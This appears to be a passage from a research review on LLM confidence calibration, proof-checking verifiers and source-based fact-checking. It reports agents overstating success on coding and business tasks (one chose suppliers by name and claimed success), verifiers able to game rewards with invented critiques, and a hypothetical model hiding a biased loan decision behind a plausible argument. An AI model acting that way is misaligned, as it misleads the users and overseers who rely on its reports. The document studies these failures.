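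Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is right. Sarfati and colleagues did this for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. The probes had a much lower calibration error than the percentages the model stated, and the same was true for two general-purpose models. Some of the team work at Eternis, which developed the forecaster. Training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong, and outsiders can't use one on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

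### Stated confidence and agreement compared

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how well two of these methods separate right answers from wrong ones. They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 sets of questions. The models answered each question ten times and stated a confidence each time, and the team calculated the AUROC that a user would get from fewer samples. For stated confidence, they averaged the percentages attached to the most common answer. They also calculated a combined score, which is the plain average of stated confidence and agreement.

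| AUROC | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

This is good evidence for the basic claim. All the averages are well above 0.5, and the combined score with two samples beats either method alone with eight. This matters in practice because each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another long chain of reasoning. The gain is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which gives a very coarse score, and the stated percentages add detail. Del and colleagues also found that the two methods rank answers least alike when there are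 few samples and when the subject is maths, and that combining them helped most in those cases.

Results on some question sets differ from the averages. With up to eight samples, agreement overtakes stated confidence on four of the 17 sets, although Del and colleagues write that it doesn't. The clearest case is law, where stated confidence reaches 0.594 with eight samples and agreement reaches 0.668. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, agreement leads by 0.900 to 0.817, though there are only 60 problems and the uncertainty is large. In physics and engineering the lead is less than 0.01. A user who picks a method based on the averages could therefore pick the wrong one for their subject. Most of the questions were multiple choice and the rest had numerical answers, so matches were easy to count. Agreement may work less well for code or essays.

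### Errors that every sample shares

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. It helps with errors that vary between attempts, such as a slip in a long calculation, because slips tend to produce different wrong numbers while correct attempts produce the same one. It can't help if the model has learned something false or misreads the question in the same way each time. If a model writes the averaging function ten times and every version divides by `len(numbers)` without handling an empty list, agreement is 100% and the semantic entropy is 0. Both scores would be the same if all ten versions were correct, because neither formula depends on the right answer.

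Taking more samples doesn't expose an error that the model usually repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer on 95% of its attempts, ten attempts will all match about 60% of the time, and a thousand attempts will show agreement very close to 95%. The extra samples only give a better estimate of how often the model repeats that answer. By contrast, the test that calls `average([])` fails every faulty version, however many there are.

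Adding stated confidence can help if the model repeats a wrong answer but rates it low, which may explain some of the benefit of combining the two scores. But a model that has learned a false fact is unlikely to rate it low, and even the combined score gives many wrong answers scores similar to those of correct ones. With eight samples in the humanities group, it ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about 23% of random pairs, counting half of any ties.

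### ConfidenceBench

The companies behind many leading models restrict access to token probabilities, so *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the confidence that models state as a percentage. Each of 15 model configurations answered the same 200 private multiple-choice questions three times. Fifty questions involve spatial reasoning, 50 are precise calculations, and 50 ask for a specific word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a particular Harry Potter chapter. The other 50 have answers that are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

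The main measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 configurations did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, largely because it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. GPT-5 scored better with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141), but high effort brought no further improvement (0.121).

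One human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each, and scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and the volunteer was right on only 70.5% of the questions, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If the volunteer had stated 70.5% confidence on every question, the score would have been 0.208. The equivalent score for Gemini is 0.143. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by only 0.04. The volunteer seems to have had a better sense of which answers were right, although one person's results can't represent people in general.

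### Training a model to report honest probabilities

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of response that earn a higher reward more likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. As Wang and colleagues write the formula, the reward is:

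z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence as a fraction. A right answer at 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer scores −0.64 at 80% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%.

The penalty is the Brier score for a single answer, and squaring the gap is what makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty works out as:

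p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first part of the right-hand side doesn't depend on c, and the second is smallest when c equals p. If the true chance of being correct is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Without the square, the penalty would teach the model to exaggerate, because the average would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. The reward for correctness is also needed, because otherwise a model could avoid every penalty by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

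Finlay and colleagues extended this idea in CALIBER, which trains a model to state its confidence once before reasoning and once after answering. The model makes several attempts at each problem. Training compares the confidence before reasoning with the share of attempts that succeeded, and the confidence after answering with whether that particular answer was right. The team trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and tested them on 1,000 others. These are the results for confidence after answering:

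| | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Reward of Damani and colleagues | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Training for correct answers alone raised the larger model's accuracy from 75.1% to 83.3% but made its confidence nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Both calibration methods made confidence useful again and kept most of the accuracy gain. The figures in the table probably make the models look slightly better than they are, because the team used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report and to test it.

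CALIBER also helped on subjects not covered in training. For the larger model, ECE on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 0.248 to 0.025, and AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which the model answered only about 5% correctly, ECE fell from 0.887 to 0.399. That is a large improvement, but the model's stated confidence still differed from its actual accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average, so good calibration may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

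In these tests, Damani and colleagues' reward improved both ECE and AUROC, but AUROC did not improve when Wang and colleagues used the same reward in their Qwen3-8B experiment. The two groups used different models and training problems, which may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only reward percentages the model outputs, so a model that almost never outputs 30% has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right. After training, their model solved 39.1% fewer problems on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

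Their remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model examples of varied confidence before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result. If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns the low percentages attached to wrong responses but doesn't learn to imitate their reasoning. Wang and colleagues report better calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

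### Confidence that hardly varies

Without such training, many models give nearly every answer a high score. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven small open models on 524 trivia questions and prompted them to state a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable responses stated a confidence of 95% or more, although the models answered only 59–76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a confidence below 50%. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 and depended on the few answers with lower scores.

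Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but with that prompt five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right. The models' average confidence was somewhat lower on the harder questions, which suggests that their confidence carries some information about difficulty even when the percentages barely move. Cacioli limits the conclusion to small models and one very short prompt, and a better prompt might draw out more information.

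Much larger models can behave the same way. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reported an audit of agents from six companies. Each agent answered 41 questions about invented financial documents three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the agents had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 did much better. It rated 97 answers at 90 or above, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right.

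When the agents had to search the full collection, they gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80%, across all six companies. That figure depends on the automatic grader, which sometimes rejected a correct answer for its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share falls to about 50%. In both cases, high-confidence answers were often wrong, but the size of the problem is uncertain. The 41 questions are also too few to rank the companies.

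### Agents judging their own coding work

Confidence estimates have been especially unreliable when agents judge their own work on long coding tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For each attempt, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The team collected estimates before and after the attempt, and again with instructions to look for bugs first.

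| | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and some of their tests reject correct code. But even if the tests had rejected correct patches on 30 of these 100 tasks, the success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the estimates the agents gave after an ordinary review.

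The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. After an ordinary review, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. Estimates made before the attempt, when the agents had less information, did slightly better for all three. The differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the finished patch helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewing agent and draws its attention away from how hard the task is.

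Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The decline did not help distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, because the average estimates for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout.

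Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). A user could get the same benefit by subtracting a constant. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests that those two agents found real problems, although neither difference is statistically significant with only 100 tasks.

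A smaller case study, *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), points to a possible cause. The researchers gave agents tasks in a business management system, such as filling orders within a budget. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules. One agent that had to buy only from American suppliers selected suppliers with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names, and its code ran without errors. Ivanov and colleagues think agents learn to treat working code as a sign of success, because a coding mistake produces an error message and a broken business rule usually doesn't.

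### Using confidence to direct checking

Where scores vary, they can help people decide what to check. In Sánchez's audit, Claude Fable 5 gave a numerical confidence for 118 of its answers from the full document collection, and 23 of those were wrong. A reviewer who checked only the 37 answers rated below 90 would have found 14 of the 23. GPT-5.6 Sol rated only five of its 123 answers below 90. Four of those five were wrong, but a reviewer who checked only those five would have missed the other 22 wrong answers.

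A system can also use a model's confidence to decide how much computation to use on a question. Sarfati and colleagues had a forecasting model answer before reasoning, then measured the spread of its possible answers. Accepting the early answer when the spread was small cut the number of generated tokens by 30–47% with no loss of accuracy. A system could also send questions on which the model has low confidence to a stronger model or a person, or decline to answer them. These uses require only that confidence rank answers reasonably well, which a developer can test on past answers from the same kind of work.

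A confidence score is much less useful once someone starts checking an answer, because it applies to the whole answer, which may mix correct and incorrect claims. Sánchez describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone or confidence. A low score would have been justified, but it wouldn't have shown which parts to distrust. Such a score also gives the model nothing specific to correct, so the only obvious response is to try again.

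One coding task in the study by Kaddour and colleagues was to make a book-search service return an extra identifier. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the service fetches. After an ordinary review, the agent gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. When told to look for bugs, it gave 25% and explained that `get_doc`, the function that builds the response, would still leave the identifier out. The patch did fail. A developer who saw only the 25% would know to be careful, but one who also read the explanation could open `get_doc` and check whether the identifier was there.

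## The view that a second model can find the errors in reasoning

Supporters of this view want every important answer to receive criticism as specific as the warning about `get_doc`. They think a second model can provide it by checking the generator's reasoning for mistakes. This would be most valuable for arguments in ordinary language, which test suites can't check and which are often very hard to translate into Lean. Most of the research is on mathematical proofs, where experts can usually agree on whether a step follows from the ones before it.

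### When checking is easier than producing

The writer of a proof has to find an approach that works and get every step right, while a critic can refute the proof by finding one step that fails. Judging a step usually takes just the few facts it relies on. But the critic's advantage applies only to rejecting proofs. To accept one correctly, a verifier has to be right about every step and notice anything missing. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the steps of a 20-step proof right only about 36% of the time.

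Checking is easier with a correct solution to compare against. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had models grade solutions to olympiad problems with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. On average, the models agreed more closely with experts when they had both. Without them, a model has to work out a solution itself before it can judge someone else's. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a judge with a reference solution doesn't need to be a strong model to give a pass or fail. Reference solutions are helpful for running benchmarks, but someone who asks a new question doesn't have one.

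Lu and colleagues found that verifiers improved results most in maths and logic. A factual question may involve no reasoning to check, in which case the second model must know the answer. A model that writes proofs well may still be bad at checking them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) but graded IMO proofs with only 50% accuracy.

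### From scores to critiques

The first verifiers of this kind only produced scores. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct. They labelled each training solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key, so the reasoning had no effect on the label. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a solution and trained a verifier to score each step.

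Human labels for every step are expensive, so later teams generated them automatically. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that such a label shows whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Researchers have since turned to verifiers that write a critique before giving a verdict.

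A short proof shows the difference. Suppose a problem asks for the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every whole number n. The answer is 6, and a model writes:

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is the product of three consecutive numbers.
2. Of any three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3.
3. A number divisible by a and by b is always divisible by ab, so the product is divisible by 6.
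4. For n = 2 the product is 6, so no larger number always divides it. The answer is 6.

The rule in step 3 is false. For example, 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The rule works only if a and b have no common factor above 1. This is true of 2 and 3, so the product really is divisible by 6, but the reason given is wrong. The verifiers might respond as follows:

- A verifier trained on final answers gives the solution a high score, such as 97%, because solutions with the right answer counted as correct in its training.
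- A step scorer trained on human labels gives step 3 a low score. This shows where the problem is but not what it is.
- A step scorer trained on continuations may give step 3 a high score, because solutions that continue from "divisible by 6" usually end with the right answer.
- A critic rejects the proof and writes: "Step 3 uses a false rule. 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6, but not by 24."

Only the critic shows where the error is, and a reader can check it with a single division. If training rewarded this solution for its final answer, the generator would be more likely to use the same rule again, including on problems where the rule gives a wrong result. Many problems also ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare.

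### DeepSeekMath-V2

A critic model can reach the right verdict for a made-up reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to prevent this when they trained a model to write and check proofs.

They trained the verifier first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier learned to list the issues in a proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's.

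This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier could receive all of it by scoring a bad proof correctly and inventing the issues. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed issues exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating and continued training the verifier. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward, so they are weak evidence that experts would have seen an equal improvement.

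Next came the generator. At first, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The team trained it to write a proof followed by an honest critique, with this reward for output in the required format:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score agreement × critique quality)

The verifier supplies the proof score. Score agreement is 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and the generator's score for its own proof, and critique quality is the rating from the second check. If a proof scores 0 and the generator claims it is perfect, the reward is 0. If the generator also scores that proof 0 and describes the flaws accurately, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate critique earns 1, so the generator gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes.

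As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. To label a new proof, the team ran the verifier several times and checked whether the issues it reported were real. If enough of the runs that gave the lowest score had reported real issues, the proof got that score. If no run found a real issue, the proof got a score of 1. The team discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

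For the hardest contest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 critiques. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and earned 73.8% of the points at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, both gold-medal results. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

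These scores are impressive, but they measure the whole system, not how much the second check contributed. They also don't give a false-accept rate, because the experts marked only the best proof for each of 24 problems. Shao and colleagues report further gains from repeated revision, and better results than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. DeepSeek's own verifier graded those proofs, and the generator had trained against earlier versions of it, so the comparison probably favours DeepSeek's model.

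### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce measured how well models find errors in difficult proofs. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. After filtering, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps.

Fifty-two annotators labelled the steps, 35 of them with a graduate degree in maths or a related field. They could consult the official solutions but had to accept other valid approaches. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators marked 58% of the steps correct. Only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps.

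The team then tested 29 verifiers, including these six:

| | Correct steps recognised | Wrong steps caught | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 88.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 97.6% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 97.6% | 20.3% |
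| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 97.6% | 16.5% |

All six models recognised most correct steps, and they differed mainly in how many wrong ones they caught. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions but also 132 of the 158 wrong ones. Only 24% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 21% of all the solutions. For GPT-5, 78% of accepted solutions were correct. Older models built to score individual steps also did poorly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had led an easier benchmark, caught 22.1% of the wrong steps.

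Rejecting a wrong solution is easier than finding its first error. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the wrong solutions when it judged every step, but when asked for the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in only 62.7%. It therefore probably rejected some solutions for the wrong reason.

The models that caught the most errors were roughly those best at solving hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need a certain level of solving ability, which would make it difficult to check a strong model with a much weaker one. More reasoning also helped. Raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its combined score for recognising correct steps and catching wrong ones from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100.

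The three generators also judged their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.9% of the correct steps in its own work but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been hard to find, rather than Gemini being blind to its own mistakes. GPT-5 was the more reliable critic of its own work. Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps correct whichever model had written them.

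All three models judged the steps of their own solutions more accurately than they wrote them. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the comparison is a weak test, because a verifier that marks every step correct would match the generator's accuracy without checking anything. Across all the solutions, Llama-3.3-70B marked nearly every step correct, and about 61% of its verdicts were right. About 88% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, well above the 58% it would have scored by always answering "correct".

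### Results with newer models

In 2026, Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on the same benchmark. They ran it eight times on each solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps. The figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 78.7%, because extra runs can only increase the number of steps flagged, including correct ones. Pandit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they took a majority vote over several quick judgments by a smaller model, perhaps because a vote discards errors that only a few runs flag.

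Barkallah and colleagues also tried rewriting each proof before checking it. A model divided the proof into small claims, each with its assumptions and a short proof, and then checked each claim separately. In one olympiad solution, the generator had shown that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. Later it assumed that all the non-zero members had the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second. The rewritten version put the two statements side by side, and the verifier caught the mismatch. Rewriting didn't help the verifier catch noticeably more of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, but it reduced false objections by 28%.

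Research papers were much harder to check. The team collected 100 mathematical papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, with or without rewriting. The larger GPT-5.5 checked 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, it found 66% of the errors with rewriting and 54% without, and about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. Only three of the proofs were correct, so the test shows little about how often GPT-5.5 would reject correct proofs.

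Models also tend to grade too generously. Ospanov and colleagues built their test from 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, inserting subtle errors that should lower the grade by a known number of points out of 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical grades and 0 means chance agreement, with larger differences penalised more. Two experts agreed at 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. In one setup, Gemini 3 Pro Preview graded 1.35 points too high on average and Kimi K2.5 graded 2.24 too high, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.69 too low. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of university-level proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%.

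A stricter procedure can reduce this generosity, but sometimes it also rejects more valid proofs. The grading procedure in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) cut false accepts of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5, but false rejects rose and overall agreement with human graders didn't improve. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports better results on 21 proofs. With simpler procedures, GPT-5.4 accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones. A strict step-by-step checker rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

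*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs pass it. One author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but even if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, ten chosen at random would all be correct about 6% of the time.

Critics can also help choose between conflicting answers. In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave, and the question is how many are still outside. A small model's three attempts gave 90, 15 and 75. The attempt that gave 90 left out the 15 returning bees. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a larger model the conflicting steps but not the final answers. If the larger model refuted a step behind the chosen answer, the small model tried again. Across 4,868 questions in maths, logic and medicine,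 this corrected 63 answers and made 29 correct answers wrong. Average accuracy across the five benchmarks rose only from 72.1% to 72.7%.

### Errors that critics miss

A missing case or justification gives a verifier no false statement to test directly. When a solution in *Hard2Verify* left out a whole case, the annotators had to mark its conclusion wrong because no other step contained the error. Pandit and colleagues read several solutions that the open model Seed-OSS-36B had wrongly accepted and found many such gaps. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and ignored one of them.

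Models that write better proofs can also miss gaps in reasoning. *AdvancedMathBench* found that GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, nearly 90% of which contained reasoning or structural errors, such as unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments. GPT-5.5 made relatively few such errors in its own proofs.

Errors also become harder to catch as generators improve. In *Hard2Verify*, all three models caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which got only four of its 72 solutions entirely right. If this pattern continues, verifiers will catch a smaller share of the errors made by future generators than of those made by today's. DeepSeek addressed this by repeatedly retraining the verifier on new proofs, which works only as long as someone or something can label them correctly.

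Finally, a critic reads the written argument, which may not be how the model reached its answer. A model might have memorized that the answer to the n³ − n problem is 6 and then write a derivation that ends with 6. This does no harm in a proof, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. It matters more when people assume the written reasons are the real ones. A model could reject a loan application because of the applicant's name and then write a valid argument based on income, and a critic would find no error in that argument.

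## The view that a second model can check text against sources

A critic who reads an argument for refusing a loan can tell whether the refusal follows from the applicant's stated income, but needs a document such as a payslip to tell whether that income is correct. Biographies, news summaries and research reports consist largely of claims that, like the stated income, depend on facts outside the text. Some researchers therefore give a second model source documents to check the text against. When a claim fails, the model can return it with the passage that contradicts it.

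### Checking one claim at a time

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims that each state one fact.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Search for evidence on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts, usually into the share of claims that the evidence supports.

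The view that a second model can check text against sources goes back mainly to two papers. In *FActScore* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia. In *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which searches the web for each claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains why later systems changed these methods. FActScore's way of extracting claims suits only biographies. SAFE works on other subjects and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, but according to the VeriScore paper (2024), that step also removes many claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate step to rewrite claims so that they make sense on their own.

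Two newer systems mainly save time. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore uses a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips the evidence search for claims the model is already confident about. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) sets the confidence threshold for skipping the search at 0.995. Above that threshold, the verdict comes from the model's memory, so a falsehood the model has learned can pass without a search.

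As an example, suppose a model writes about an invented chemist: "Clara Whitlock is a chemist who was born in Leeds in 1948. She left Norbury University in 1994, a year after it investigated faked data in her department." A checker might return:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Whitlock is a chemist. | A university page calls her a professor of chemistry. | Supported |
| Clara Whitlock was born in Leeds. | An encyclopedia gives her birthplace as York. | Contradicted |
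| Clara Whitlock was born in 1948. | None found | No evidence |
| Clara Whitlock left Norbury University in 1994. | A university newsletter reports her departure that year. | Supported |
| Norbury University investigated faked data in Clara Whitlock's department in 1993. | A newspaper reported the investigation. | Supported |

The evidence supports three of the five claims, so the score is 60%. The wrong birthplace and the unconfirmed birth year lower the score equally, although the year may be right. The score also depends on how the checker splits the text into claims, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. If the checker keeps "born in Leeds in 1948" as one claim, the same biography scores three out of four, or 75%.

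A writer can also raise the score without improving the biography. Deleting the birth details gives three out of three, or 100%. Adding ten trivial truths, such as that Whitlock is a scientist, gives 13 out of 15, or 87%. Such padding affects real measurements. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were irrelevant to the question, the share of supported claims fell by 4–15 percentage points for every training method that produced long answers. They also found that switching the evidence source or the LLM judge changed the scores more than any of the training methods they compared did.

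Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called F1@K, which penalises answers that say too little. Let S be the number of supported claims, T the total number of claims, and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Then:

P = S / T, R = min(1, S / K), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the Whitlock biography has P = 0.6 and R = 0.3, so it scores 0.40. Deleting the birth details now raises the score only to 0.46, but adding the ten trivial truths raises it to 0.93, because the measure counts supported claims regardless of their importance. If Whitlock is famous for a malaria drug that the biography never mentions, there is no claim about the drug to check. Detecting an omission requires a list of what the text should contain. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) takes this list from the facts in a reference answer, but most new questions don't come with a reference answer.

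Text can also mislead when every claim in it is true. Suppose the investigation concerned a colleague and Whitlock left for a better job. Both claims in the second sentence are correct, but readers will probably conclude that she left because of faked data. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content that implies something false or unsupported. The second sentence passes even under the stricter rule for combining verdicts in *DeepFact* (2026), which requires every claim in a sentence to have support. The false impression comes from putting the two facts side by side, and splitting the text into claims separates them.

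### When splitting changes the claim

A claim can also change meaning out of context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's position on government regulations. A checker that sees only the claim might find that he opposed regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false, although that finding doesn't contradict the original sentence. Restoring the context helps, but it conflicts with the aim of isolating single facts, as *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also describes.

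Such errors may be fairly rare on some kinds of text. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 randomly chosen segments by hand and found problems with how 11 had been split, including five in which the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the faulty splits hardly changed the average score.

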